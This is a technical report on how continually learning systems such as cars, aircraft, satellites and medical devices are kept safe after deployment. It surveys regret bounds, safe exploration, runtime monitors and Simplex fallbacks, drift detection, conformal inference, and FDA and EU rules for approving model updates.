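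*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) adapts the Seldonian test to conditions that change gradually. The algorithm tests a forecast of a policy's performance instead of its past average. It estimates how the policy would have performed at successive times, extends the trend into the future and calculates a confidence interval for the result. This works if the changes are smooth, but there is no earlier trend from which to forecast the effect of a new kind of vehicle or a sudden sensor fault.

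### Guarantees about the learning rule

When updates come too quickly to test, developers can try to prove that the learning rule itself behaves well. The most common guarantee limits its regret, which is the number of mistakes the learner makes minus the number that the best fixed model would have made on the same inputs. Researchers choose that model with hindsight, after seeing all T inputs:

regret(T) = mistakes of the learner − mistakes of the best fixed model.

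Hedge, an algorithm that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997, shows how such a guarantee works. It keeps a weight for each of N models and at each step picks one model at random, with probability proportional to its weight. Once the correct answer is known, it multiplies the weight of every model that was wrong by a factor below 1, so models that keep making mistakes are soon almost never picked. With a suitable factor, the expected regret is at most √(T ln N / 2). For ten models and a million steps, that is at most about 1,070 more mistakes than the best of the ten makes.

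The proof does not require the inputs to be independent or the conditions to stay the same. Unlike any test-set bound, its result holds for every sequence of inputs fixed in advance, even one chosen to be difficult.

This guarantee is weak for safety, though. A regret of √T over a million steps allows 1,000 excess errors. That is an average of 0.1%, but the bound doesn't limit when the errors happen, so they could all fall in the first 1,000 steps. A braking system that makes ten decisions a second would then be wrong for its first 100 seconds on the road. A learner with low regret can also perform badly if the best fixed model does. And the calculation assumes that the learner and the fixed model face the same inputs, but a learner's error can take the car off the road, where its inputs are different from those the fixed model would have faced.

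Safe exploration methods address the timing problem by trying to avoid every unsafe action, including the early ones. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015), Yanan Sui, Alkis Gotovos and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, which tunes a system's settings while it runs. SafeOpt starts with at least one setting that engineers know to be safe and assumes that safety changes smoothly from one setting to the next. After each trial, a statistical model gives a range for how safe each setting could be. SafeOpt adds a new setting to the safe set only if the worst value in its range is still acceptable. It then tries the setting with the widest range among the safe ones that might perform best or help extend the safe set.

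Suppose engineers measure safety by a score that must not fall below zero, and the current setting scores at least 5. If the score can't change by more than 2 for each unit of the setting, every setting within 2.5 units is safe to try. But if the score can actually change by 10 per unit, a setting 2.5 units away could score −20. SafeOpt's guarantee depends on the engineers setting this limit correctly before exploration begins. SafeOpt also never crosses an unsafe region, so it may miss a better setting on the other side.

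Christian Fiedler, Johanna Menn and colleagues found in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that practical versions of SafeOpt usually replace the theoretical error bounds with rules of thumb, which invalidates the safety proof. They also identify the usual mathematical form of the smoothness assumption as a central obstacle to real use, and propose a version of the algorithm that needs only a limit on how fast the function can change, as in the example above. An engineer can sometimes derive that limit from physics, but nobody knows how to derive it for the millions of parameters in a neural network.

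### Limits on what may change

Developers can also leave most of the tested model unchanged. The National Academies describe temperature scaling, which corrects a classifier that is overconfident or underconfident in its answers. It divides all the model's internal scores by one positive number before turning them into probabilities. Learning that number takes very little data. A self-driving car could learn it in operation, because its sensors record within seconds where the vehicles and pedestrians around it actually went. The division never changes which answer scores highest, so the adjusted model always chooses the same answer as the tested one. The new probabilities can still change what the car does if it brakes only above a certain probability.

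*LiSA* (2026) applies a similar idea to guardrails, the filters that allow or refuse requests to an AI model. The basic filter stays fixed, while the system periodically updates a memory of rules based on mistakes that users report. Because these reports are few and sometimes wrong, the system applies a broad rule only when enough reports support it. The fixed filter remains available as a fallback, but the combined system changes as its memory does, so it needs testing as a whole.

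In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate a lower and an upper limit for every parameter, so that any model within the limits reaches a stated accuracy on the original task. They use the range calculations of formal verification, but with ranges of parameters instead of pixels. An algorithm widens the limits as far as it can while keeping the worst-case accuracy acceptable. The model can then learn from any data by any method, provided the system moves any parameter that leaves its limits back to the nearest permitted value. Because the group measures accuracy on the original task with a finite held-out sample, they add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

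One calculation therefore covers an unlimited number of later updates, which no finite set of tests can do. The group tested it on handwritten digits, small photographs, hate speech and reviews in several languages, and reports that it matched or outperformed methods without a guarantee. But the calculated ranges grow looser with each layer, so the early layers of a deep network can hardly change. In the experiment with photographs, only the last layer kept learning after the first task.

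*SafeAdapt* used the same method for the policy on the frozen lake. With the limits, the policy avoided every hole on the old lake in all ten repetitions and still learned to cross the new one every time. An older method, which discourages changes to important parameters but doesn't forbid them, kept the policy safe in six of ten repetitions. On larger, 8-by-8 lakes, the limits somewhat reduced performance on the new task.

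Anisimov and colleagues had to list every square where some move was unsafe, which is easy on a small grid but impossible for camera images. The guarantee also covers only the old lake, so the policy can still fall into a hole on the new one, where it is now working. Similarly, the limits for classifiers protect accuracy only under the old conditions. These methods prevent forgetting, but developers need other evidence that the model has learned the new task safely.

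### A framework from the US Navy

*Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes a design that combines limits, tests and monitors. The researchers, at a US Navy research centre, want to track aircraft automatically on carrier decks, where the view changes with weather and light. Several small neural networks classify each image, and a manager component weights their answers by measures of how much to trust each one.

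Each network has two sets of parameters. The active set learns from incoming images, while the reserved set changes only when three conditions hold. First, a human supervisor must approve the change, unless the operators have switched off this requirement. Second, the new parameters must meet the safety and performance standards. Third, either the current reserved parameters fail those standards, or the operators have chosen to maximise performance and the new parameters are better. A monitor uses a stored test set to detect forgetting, and can warn users, start retraining or shut the system down.

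The group tested parts of the design on images of handwritten digits, which they rotated step by step to imitate changing conditions. A network that had learned digits rotated by up to 10 degrees correctly classified all the test images rotated by 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% of those rotated by 90 to 120 degrees. When the rotation changed slowly, retraining and quickly replacing the parameters kept the system accurate well beyond its original range. When the rotation changed quickly, retraining made no significant difference, so a model that keeps learning can fail when it most needs to adapt. The published description gives similar step sizes for the slow and fast tests, which makes it hard to tell how fast a change the system can follow. Each result also averages only three runs.

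Without labels in service, the system has to estimate its accuracy from the trust measures. These fell along with accuracy in the experiments, but a network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer when it is given a kind of image that was not in its training data. Goodman and colleagues did not test the components that predict future failures and certify the system, and they have not yet used images from a real ship.

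### Trials outside simulation

Low-stakes systems have learned continuously for years. *Ad Click Prediction* (2013), by Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google, describes a model that updated itself as people clicked on advertisements or ignored them. Its learning algorithm came from research on regret. Each click provides a label almost at once, and a wrong prediction does little harm, so an early burst of errors hardly matters.

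Safe exploration has worked on small machines. In 2016, Felix Berkenkamp, Angela Schoellig and Andreas Krause used SafeOpt to tune the controller of a real quadrotor drone. The algorithm started from safe settings that performed poorly and improved them without human help, though it had only a few to adjust.

Automatic tests of each update have less support of this kind. The studies of students' grades and the marketing policy used data from real people, but only from existing records. The insulin policy treated only simulated patients.

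NASA ran the most demanding trials, using an F-15 fighter with an adaptive neural network in its flight controls. A conventional controller flew the aircraft, and the network learned in flight to add corrections when the aircraft's response differed from the expected response. Other software limited these corrections, and the pilot could return to the conventional controls. In tests that John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes reported in 2007, the system imitated damage by freezing one of the two horizontal tail surfaces in flight, and pilots tried to fly in formation with another aircraft, with and without the network. Learning generally improved the control of pitch, the up-and-down movement of the nose, but it tended to cause oscillations in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response amplified each other.

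These flights show that bounded learning can work in a crewed aircraft with a trained test pilot and a way to switch the learning off. They don't establish a failure rate. A controller that improves control in one axis and worsens it in another would also not pass the usual test for an airliner.

Even a very simple form of adaptation can be dangerous. The X-15, a rocket plane that NASA flew in the 1960s, had a controller that continuously adjusted how strongly the control surfaces responded. In November 1967, one X-15 went into a spin at high altitude. The pilot, Michael Adams, came out of the spin, but the controller had begun to oscillate and failed to reduce its response as the air grew denser. The aircraft broke up and Adams died. Several other things had gone wrong on the flight, including an electrical fault. The controller could change only a few numbers within fixed limits, but some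 permitted values were unsafe in certain flight conditions.

The evidence for proven limits on a neural network's parameters comes from benchmarks and grid worlds, and nobody has yet shown that these limits keep a real machine safe.

### Keeping the safety case current

The safety case has to change with the model, whichever strategy developers choose. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that a single certification before deployment suits such systems poorly. It proposes a continuous assurance case, which links each claim to its evidence and assumptions. Data collected in operation can then strengthen or overturn a claim. If a new pedestrian detector still gives the braking system the same kind of output with the same error limits, engineers may only have to repeat the detector's tests. If it reports distances differently, they have to review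 every claim about braking. Researchers still need reliable rules for deciding which claims remain valid after an update.

The parts around the model need retesting too. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, points out that an update can upset a monitor's calibration or make a safety filter incompatible with the new policy. A monitor that recognised the old policy's mistakes may also miss those of the new one. Release tests should therefore run the updated policy together with its monitor, filter and fallback.

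*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which deals with systems that learn to predict their surroundings, sets out steps for checking each update. Developers first run the new version on stored sets of ordinary and difficult cases. They then run it alongside the old one, or give it to a small share of users, and record how often somebody has to intervene. If the results get worse, they stop the learning, restore an earlier version, narrow the conditions of use or ask people to review the system. The stored cases can reveal forgetting, and the live trial can reveal problems with new conditions, though only those common enough to appear during the trial.

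The paper warns that successful adaptation is not evidence that a system is still safe after an update. It finds little direct evidence so far that anyone can automatically recertify systems that update continuously. The National Academies likewise found little in research, standards or engineering practice on how to evaluate learned components in operation.

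## How far can runtime safeguards stand in for evidence about the learner?

In NASA's F-15 flights, engineers didn't have to predict everything the neural network might learn, because other controls limited what the network could do. In this approach, called runtime assurance, independent monitors and fallback controls keep the system within safe limits during operation, so part of the safety case rests on them instead of on the learned function.

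### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Danbing Seto, Bruce Krogh, Lui Sha and Alongkrit Chutinan presented in 1998 as a safe way to upgrade a control system while it runs. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. Engineers have verified a simpler fallback controller, which performs less well or simply stops the system. A monitor switches control between the two as the system runs.

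The monitor has to switch while the fallback can still help. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can now prevent the crash. Engineers therefore separate the admissible states, which break no safety limit, from the recoverable set, R, which is smaller:

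R = {x : if the fallback takes over in state x, the system stays admissible from then on}.

The switching rule allows a command from the advanced controller only if every state the command could lead to before the next check is in R. Otherwise the fallback takes over. A system that starts in R therefore stays there, whatever the advanced controller does.

Suppose a learned controller drives a car at no more than 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback brakes at 5 m/s², and the brakes take hold half a second after the gap to the obstacle reaches the monitor's threshold. At 20 m/s, the car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m before the brakes take hold and then needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. The monitor must therefore trigger the fallback at a gap of 50 m, whatever the learned controller commands. For a speed v and a braking rate a, the gap is 0.5v + v²/(2a).

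| Speed | Gap needed on a dry road (5 m/s²) | Gap needed on a slippery road (2.5 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 15 m | 25 m |
| 15 m/s | 30 m | 52.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 50 m | 90 m |

Below the speed cap, the monitor must also allow for the learned controller accelerating during the delay. A car at 10 m/s that speeds up at 3 m/s² for half a second needs 18.6 m to stop instead of 15 m.

The recoverable set is easy to calculate here because two numbers, gap and speed, describe the situation. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues explain that for systems with many more variables, a set calculated in advance may be far smaller than the true one, which makes the monitor intervene too often. The alternative is to simulate the fallback from the current state at every check, which takes less calculation but becomes less accurate the further ahead the simulation runs. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of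 Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that a safe switching rule can be only as good as the description of the fallback's recoverable set.

Even the fallback controller need not be proven safe in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) have the fallback propose a sequence of commands that should end in a safe state, and a program checks the sequence during operation. If it passes, the system stores it and lets the advanced controller act. If it fails, the system carries out the last sequence that passed. In a case study with groups of F-16 aircraft, neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

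### What the safety claim then rests on

The claim that the car won't hit a stationary obstacle now depends on the monitor, the fallback, the brakes and the sensors that measure distance and speed, not on what the controller has learned. All of these parts are fixed, so engineers can validate them before release. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when the learned controller changes. This is a great advantage for a system that keeps learning.

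The proof still depends on its assumptions. If the road is slippery but the monitor assumes a dry one, the car starts to brake at 50 m and hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s. A pedestrian who steps out 30 m ahead puts the car outside the recoverable set at once, so braking can only make the impact less severe. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the guarantee also fails if a fault in the operating system crashes the fallback or the monitor.

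The distance sensor matters most for this report's question. A radar can measure the gap directly, but a car that finds obstacles with a camera needs a learned perception model. That model has the same test-set problem, and the evidence for the whole safeguard can't be stronger than the evidence for the model. SMIRK's detector missed 3.2% of pedestrians within 50 m, and misses tend to come in successive frames. If a detector misses an obstacle for one second from a gap of 50 m, the car covers 20 m before the monitor reacts, and it again hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s.

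In *Certified Control* (2021), the complex software must supply evidence that an action is safe, such as laser readings that show a clear lane, for a runtime monitor to check. Checking this evidence is easier than interpreting the scene, so engineers have a smaller program to verify, though they still have to trust the readings.

### An aircraft standard and shields

ASTM International, a standards body, turned this architecture into a standard practice for aircraft, F3269. The first version, from 2017, covered drones, and a 2021 revision extended it to other aircraft. In F3269, assured parts surround an unproven "complex function". One part checks the incoming data, a safety monitor watches for violations, and a switch hands control to one or more recovery functions. Developers have to assure these parts, but not the complex function, to the level the hazard requires.

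The standard describes an architecture, and following it isn't enough to get an aircraft approved. Under EASA's rules in Europe, for example, a backup in the same constituent still wouldn't justify lowering a learned item's assurance level.

Shielding applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) calculates a shield from a formal safety rule and a simplified, finite-state model of the environment. The calculation assumes the environment always responds in the worst possible way, and finds the states from which some sequence of actions still keeps the rule. The shield then either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces any unsafe action it chooses.

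One of their examples is a water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Suppose the tank holds 100 litres, water flows in at up to 2 litres a second, and the inlet valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. If nobody draws any water, up to 6 litres can flow in before the valve can close, so the shield must prevent the valve from opening when the tank contains more than 94 litres.

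A shield works during training as well as after release, so it protects the system from the learner's first, random actions. Regret bounds lack this advantage because they allow a burst of early errors. The shield's guarantee holds only if the simplified model includes everything the environment can do, and the number of states limits the method to fairly simple rules and environments.

### Tests in flight

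Safeguards of this kind have recently flown on a fighter jet and two small satellites. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe tests from September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Their system, Guardrails, blends commands instead of switching between them. At every moment it simulates its fallback, a level 180-degree turn, and calculates the smallest margin h to any limit along the way. The aircraft then receives

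(1 − λ) × the pilot's command + λ × the fallback's command, with λ = exp(−βh),

where β sets how suddenly the system takes over. If h falls to zero, λ reaches 1 and the fallback has full control.

A human pilot deliberately tried to fly the aircraft past limits on altitude, position and g-force. Guardrails completed all 14 test points in five flights. It kept the aircraft within its altitude limits and out of the forbidden airspace, but the g-force briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the modeled ones. The aircraft also bounced gently up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, and Guardrails intervened earlier than necessary near the altitude floor. Even if the 14 test points were a random sample of dangerous situations, they would rule out only failure rates above about 19%.

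On 30 October 2025, a neural network turned the small satellite InnoCube to a commanded direction while a safeguard monitored the satellite. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, trained the network by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The safeguard, a separate module called the Safety Cage, compared the satellite's measurements with fixed limits, such as a rotation rate of 20 degrees per second about each axis. If a measurement had exceeded its limit, the module would have disabled the controller and left the satellite idle until an operator reset it.

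The network came within one degree of the target on every axis in 114 seconds. The satellite turns by spinning its reaction wheels, and the network also coped when these took up to 20 seconds to respond, a fault the simulator did not include. According to the review *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026), the Safety Cage never had to intervene in the reported experiments. The flight therefore provides evidence about the controller, but almost none about how well the Safety Cage works.

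Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) describe another satellite with a learned controller in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*. The controller had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. Before the flight, they ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the flight processor and eight with the satellite's control hardware. The processor tests revealed an error in how the software calculated its commands.

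The group also built a monitor that predicts the controller's performance from activity inside the network. On flight data, the predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, roughly 350 seconds before the sensor strayed more than 30 degrees from its target. This is a useful warning time, but one event isn't enough to estimate how often the monitor raises false alarms or misses a problem. The controller had also turned away from the target for a good reason, to avoid the Sun. The group leaves the performance of the satellite's safety guardrails to a later paper.

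### Monitors that watch the data

Simplex needs a measurable limit, such as a gap or an altitude. A sepsis model has no such limit, so engineers watch its data for signs that the evidence from before release no longer applies.

Drift detection looks for a change in a stream of cases. If the correct answers become known, the monitor can count errors. Suppose a model normally errs on 1% of cases, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever a block of 1,000 cases contains at least 20 errors. While the error rate stays at 1%, the monitor raises a false alarm about once in 300 blocks. If the rate doubles to 2%, the monitor has about a 53% chance of raising the alarm in each block, so detection takes about 2,000 cases on average. Lowering the threshold to 15 errors catches the change in the first block about nine times in ten, but causes a false alarm about once in 12 blocks.

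Without correct answers, a runtime monitor can only compare recent inputs or outputs with earlier ones, which is a poor way to detect errors. Snow changes every camera image but may not make the detector less accurate. A new strain of an infection could make the same blood readings a sign of greater danger without changing their distribution.

Other monitors check each input for signs that it differs from the training data, as SMIRK's anomaly detector did. The National Academies recommend that every learned component have such a novelty detector, and that the system also detect when it leaves its operational design domain. Both detectors usually depend on learned models that make errors of their own.

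According to the National Academies, one source of these errors is that a network learns to represent only what its training task requires. If height is enough to tell cars from lorries, the network may ignore everything else and fail to distinguish a car with a ladder sticking out behind it from any other car. Developers can test a novelty detector by withholding some known kinds of object from training, then checking whether it flags them. The result applies to future surprises only if they resemble the withheld objects, and nobody can check that before deployment.

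### When detection is impossible

A short calculation shows when no detector can work. Let P be the distribution of familiar inputs and Q the distribution of new ones. Their total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of inputs. The inputs that a detector flags are one such set, so

detection rate on Q ≤ false-alarm rate on P + distance between P and Q.

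If the total variation distance between the distributions of familiar and new inputs is 5%, any detector that flags 1% of familiar inputs can flag at most 6% of new ones. A drift monitor may still detect the change, because small differences add up over many inputs.

A large distance doesn't guarantee detection either. Any detector accepts some region of inputs, and a new kind of input may fall entirely inside it. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no method can guarantee better than random performance without assumptions about which new inputs matter. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that no algorithm can learn the task in every setting, however much data it has, and that overlap between familiar and new inputs is one cause of failure.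 It also identifies more restricted settings in which learning is possible.

Under these theorems, novelty detectors can still be useful, but a safety case has to name the kinds of novelty a detector should catch and give evidence for each, rather than claim protection from everything unforeseen.

### Adaptive conformal inference

A monitor can also correct a model's stated uncertainty as conditions change. Suppose a car predicts where a pedestrian will be one second later and gives a range that should contain the true position 90% of the time. Conformal methods set the width of the range from the size of past errors. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) adds a rule that adjusts the width after each outcome:

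α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here α is the target miss rate, 10% in this example, and α_t is the rate the method uses to set the width of the range at step t. The term err_t is 1 if the true position fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. A miss lowers α_t, which widens the next range, while each success narrows the next one slightly.

The adjustments cancel out over time. If α_t falls below 0, the range includes every position and can't miss, so α_t rises again. If it exceeds 1, the range is empty and must miss. Gibbs and Candès use this to prove that, after T steps, the average miss rate differs from α by at most

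(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

With α and α₁ both at 0.1, γ at 0.005 and 10,000 predictions, the difference is at most 1.8 percentage points. Like the regret bounds for Hedge, this bound holds even if conditions change.

The rule controls only the long-run average miss rate. If 500 of the 10,000 predictions concern children, all 500 of those ranges could miss while the overall miss rate stayed at 10%. After a sudden change, with α_t at 0.1, the method could miss 23 times in a row before the range widened to include everything. A range that wide can't help a car choose a path, so the system still needs a fallback such as braking.

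The rule also needs the true outcomes. The pedestrian's position is known a second later, if the car's sensors can still detect the pedestrian. A hospital that predicts 30-day survival for 100 patients a day will make about 3,000 predictions before it can use the first outcome to correct the method. Drift detectors that count errors have the same delay.

### When the fallback is dangerous

Braking is a good fallback because a stationary car is usually safe, though not in a tunnel or a motorway lane. The InnoCube satellite can safely sit idle because the solar panels on each of its long sides collect enough power even while it tumbles. An aeroplane can't stop, but it can circle in safe airspace. For a patient with sepsis, neither treating nor withholding treatment is always safe, so a monitor on the AI Clinician would have to hand the decision to a doctor, who must be available and have time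 to make it.

The fallback can also create new hazards. InnoCube's reaction wheels store momentum, and switching them off at high speed could set the satellite spinning. The Safety Cage therefore limits the wheels' speed long before a shutdown is needed.

The US Air Force dealt with this problem in Auto GCAS, a system that stops F-16s from flying into the ground. If it predicts a collision, it rolls the aircraft level and pulls up. In May 2016, it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues report that the system's requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. For instance, the system must not pull up during landing or aerial refuelling, and a faulty navigation sensor must not make it roll upside down and pull towards the ground.

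Preventing collisions came last partly because a pilot who distrusts the system can switch it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to do that. False alarms are hard to avoid when a monitor checks often. If it makes ten independent checks a second, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, it will produce one about every 2.8 hours on average. Waiting for three alarms in a row would make false ones much rarer, but at 20 m/s the car would lose 4 m of its gap during the two extra checks.

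Some harms have no condition that a monitor could check. A program can block a language model's attempt to open a network connection, but no simple rule detects medical advice that sounds sensible but is wrong. A second model could review the advice, but it would be another learned function that needs testing, and it may make the same mistakes as the first. The monitored condition can also leave out part of the hazard, as SMIRK's specification left out people lying on the road.

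### Evidence still needed about the learner

When a safeguard fits the hazard, developers have to show less about the learned function. Suppose tests show that a fixed controller gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the safeguard fails on one dangerous command in 10,000. If the failures are independent, an accident happens about once in 10 million hours. Testing the controller's rate takes about 3,000 hours without a dangerous command. Testing the safeguard's rate takes about 30,000 dangerous commands that it handles correctly, which engineers can produce on purpose in a simulator or on a test rig. Testing the combined rate directly would take about 30 million hours of driving, which nobody could do.

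The weak point is the assumption that the safeguard and the learned controller fail independently, as it was for Butler and Finelli's pairs of programs. Fog may cause the learned controller to make an error and block the view of the monitor's camera at the same moment. Engineers can reduce this risk by giving the monitor a different kind of sensor, and they should test the safeguard in the conditions that make the controller fail.

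If the controller keeps learning, its rate of dangerous commands can change after any update. If that rate reached one an hour, the same safeguard would allow an accident about every 10,000 hours. Developers can track how often the safeguard intervenes and stop the learning if the rate rises. Bensalem and colleagues similarly recommend analysing recorded data from operation to estimate the chance of a failure in, say, the next hour.

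Hobbs, Mote and colleagues intend runtime assurance to supplement confidence in the main controller, not replace it. For satellites that may one day train their controllers in orbit, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues expect safety to rely heavily on monitors and guardrails, because little testing can take place before each update. They say that verifying such systems will also require further techniques.

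## How are updates to a deployed model approved?

Engineers who update a satellite's controller in orbit have little time to test it first, so they have to rely on monitors. Most developers can avoid this problem by retraining the system periodically. The system still improves with use, but people only use fixed versions that somebody has tested.

Validating each new version takes time and labelled cases. Suppose changing conditions raise a detector's error rate by 0.1 percentage points a month, and retraining on recent data brings it back to its starting level. The error rate then averages 0.6 points above that level if a new version is released every year, and 0.05 points above it if one is released every month. But measuring a version's error to within one percentage point takes about 18,450 fresh labelled cases, so monthly releases require about 221,000 cases a year.

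Approval can further delay an update. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects each version of a learned model used in an aircraft to go through safety assurance. In medicine, US manufacturers have generally had to submit a new application for each significant change to a device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now lets them seek advance approval for a series of updates.

### Change control plans in the United States

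A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA with its application for a device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without applying again. The FDA proposed the idea in a discussion paper in April 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

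The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025. It keeps the three-part plan of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024):

- The description of modifications lists each planned change. It also states how often the manufacturer expects to make changes, whether software will install them automatically, and whether every device will get the same ones. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate.
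- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The manufacturer has to choose the statistical tests and pass marks in advance.
- The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and what all of them do together.

Under the 2024 edition, test data must be independent of the training and tuning data, and should generally come from different hospitals. The manufacturer compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version. If a version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. It may repeat the test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This exception needs strict limits, because a manufacturer that keeps repeating failed tests will eventually pass one by luck.

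One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive care monitor that uses a model to analyse signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient starts to become unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The model's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, must not fall more than a stated margin below the original device's. If the original detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is two points, the manufacturer has to show that each new version detects more than 88%, however many versions came before it.

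In the example, a retrained version meets these terms, so the manufacturer can release it and update the labelling. Later, the manufacturer finds that another version can predict instability before it begins. The plan has no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new application before it can advertise this ability. The FDA makes similar distinctions in its other examples.

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new application |
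|---|---|---|
| Intensive care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Analysis of skin lesions for doctors | Use on phones whose cameras meet a stated standard | Use of heat-sensitive cameras, or a version for patients |
| Advice on ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |
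| X-ray check for misplaced feeding tubes | Higher sensitivity and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung |

The ventilator example shows that even a change described in the plan isn't covered by it if the manufacturer doesn't follow the protocol. A device with a significant change outside the plan generally counts as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seize it. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application too.

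The guidance also covers updates that software installs automatically, which the FDA calls "continuous learning". The FDA will consider plans for them but warns that they are more complex. It suggests that manufacturers limit what the software may change. A plan may also let each hospital's device adapt to local patients. The manufacturer must then explain which local conditions justify a change, and may need separate test data from every hospital.

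The August 2025 edition includes a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA has also proposed similar plans for all kinds of medical devices, but that guidance was still a draft in May 2026.

### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act follows the same principle for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used to decide who gets a loan. Before selling such a system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification".

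Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment, along with the measures that will keep the system compliant.

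The wording leaves open how precise the description must be. "The model will retrain monthly on new applications" describes a procedure, while "sensitivity will stay between 88% and 95%" limits the result. An assessor can check a later version against only the second. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including lending, the provider does the assessment itself, whereas the FDA reviews every plan.

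Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its future inputs. Providers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and must deal with any loops that remain. Suppose a lender's model wrongly rejects most applicants from one district. The lender never learns whether those people would have repaid, so its retraining data contain few examples that could correct the mistake. The lender could, for example, approve a small random sample of applicants the model would reject, and use their repayment records as labels.

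These duties don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Cars and aircraft are largely outside these articles because they have their own approval laws, which must take the Act's requirements into account.

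### Small losses that add up

Approving changes in advance creates a statistical problem that Feng and colleagues call bio-creep. If each update is allowed to be up to half a percentage point worse than the last, ten updates can all pass their tests and still lower a detection rate from 87% to 82%.

The individual losses are also hard to measure, since detecting a half-point loss takes about 100 times as many test cases as detecting a five-point loss. A manufacturer that compares the tenth version with the original can easily find the accumulated loss, even if the loss at each step was almost undetectable.

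The decline can happen even when every comparison is correct. In the group's simulations, an update is acceptable if it is no more than five points worse on either sensitivity or specificity (the share of healthy people the device correctly clears) and better on at least one. Suppose a device scores 80% on both. One update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25. The next lowers specificity by 2.5 points and raises sensitivity by 1.25. Each update is acceptable, but together they lower the device's score to 78.75% on both measures.

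The group compared six rules for approving updates in simulations, each run 50 times. In the first simulation, the manufacturer kept proposing exchanges like these. In the second, proposals improved at first, then alternately got worse and better. In the third, the manufacturer retrained the same kind of model on a growing collection of data. The table gives the average sensitivity of the last approved version.

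| Rule for approving an update | Gradually worse proposals | Better and worse proposals | Retraining on more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | No better than chance | 71.1% | 95.8% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 95.6% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 95.8% |
| Compare with every approved version, within an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 95.2% |
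| The same, with more budget after each proven improvement | 77.7% | 79.9% | 95.4% |
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |

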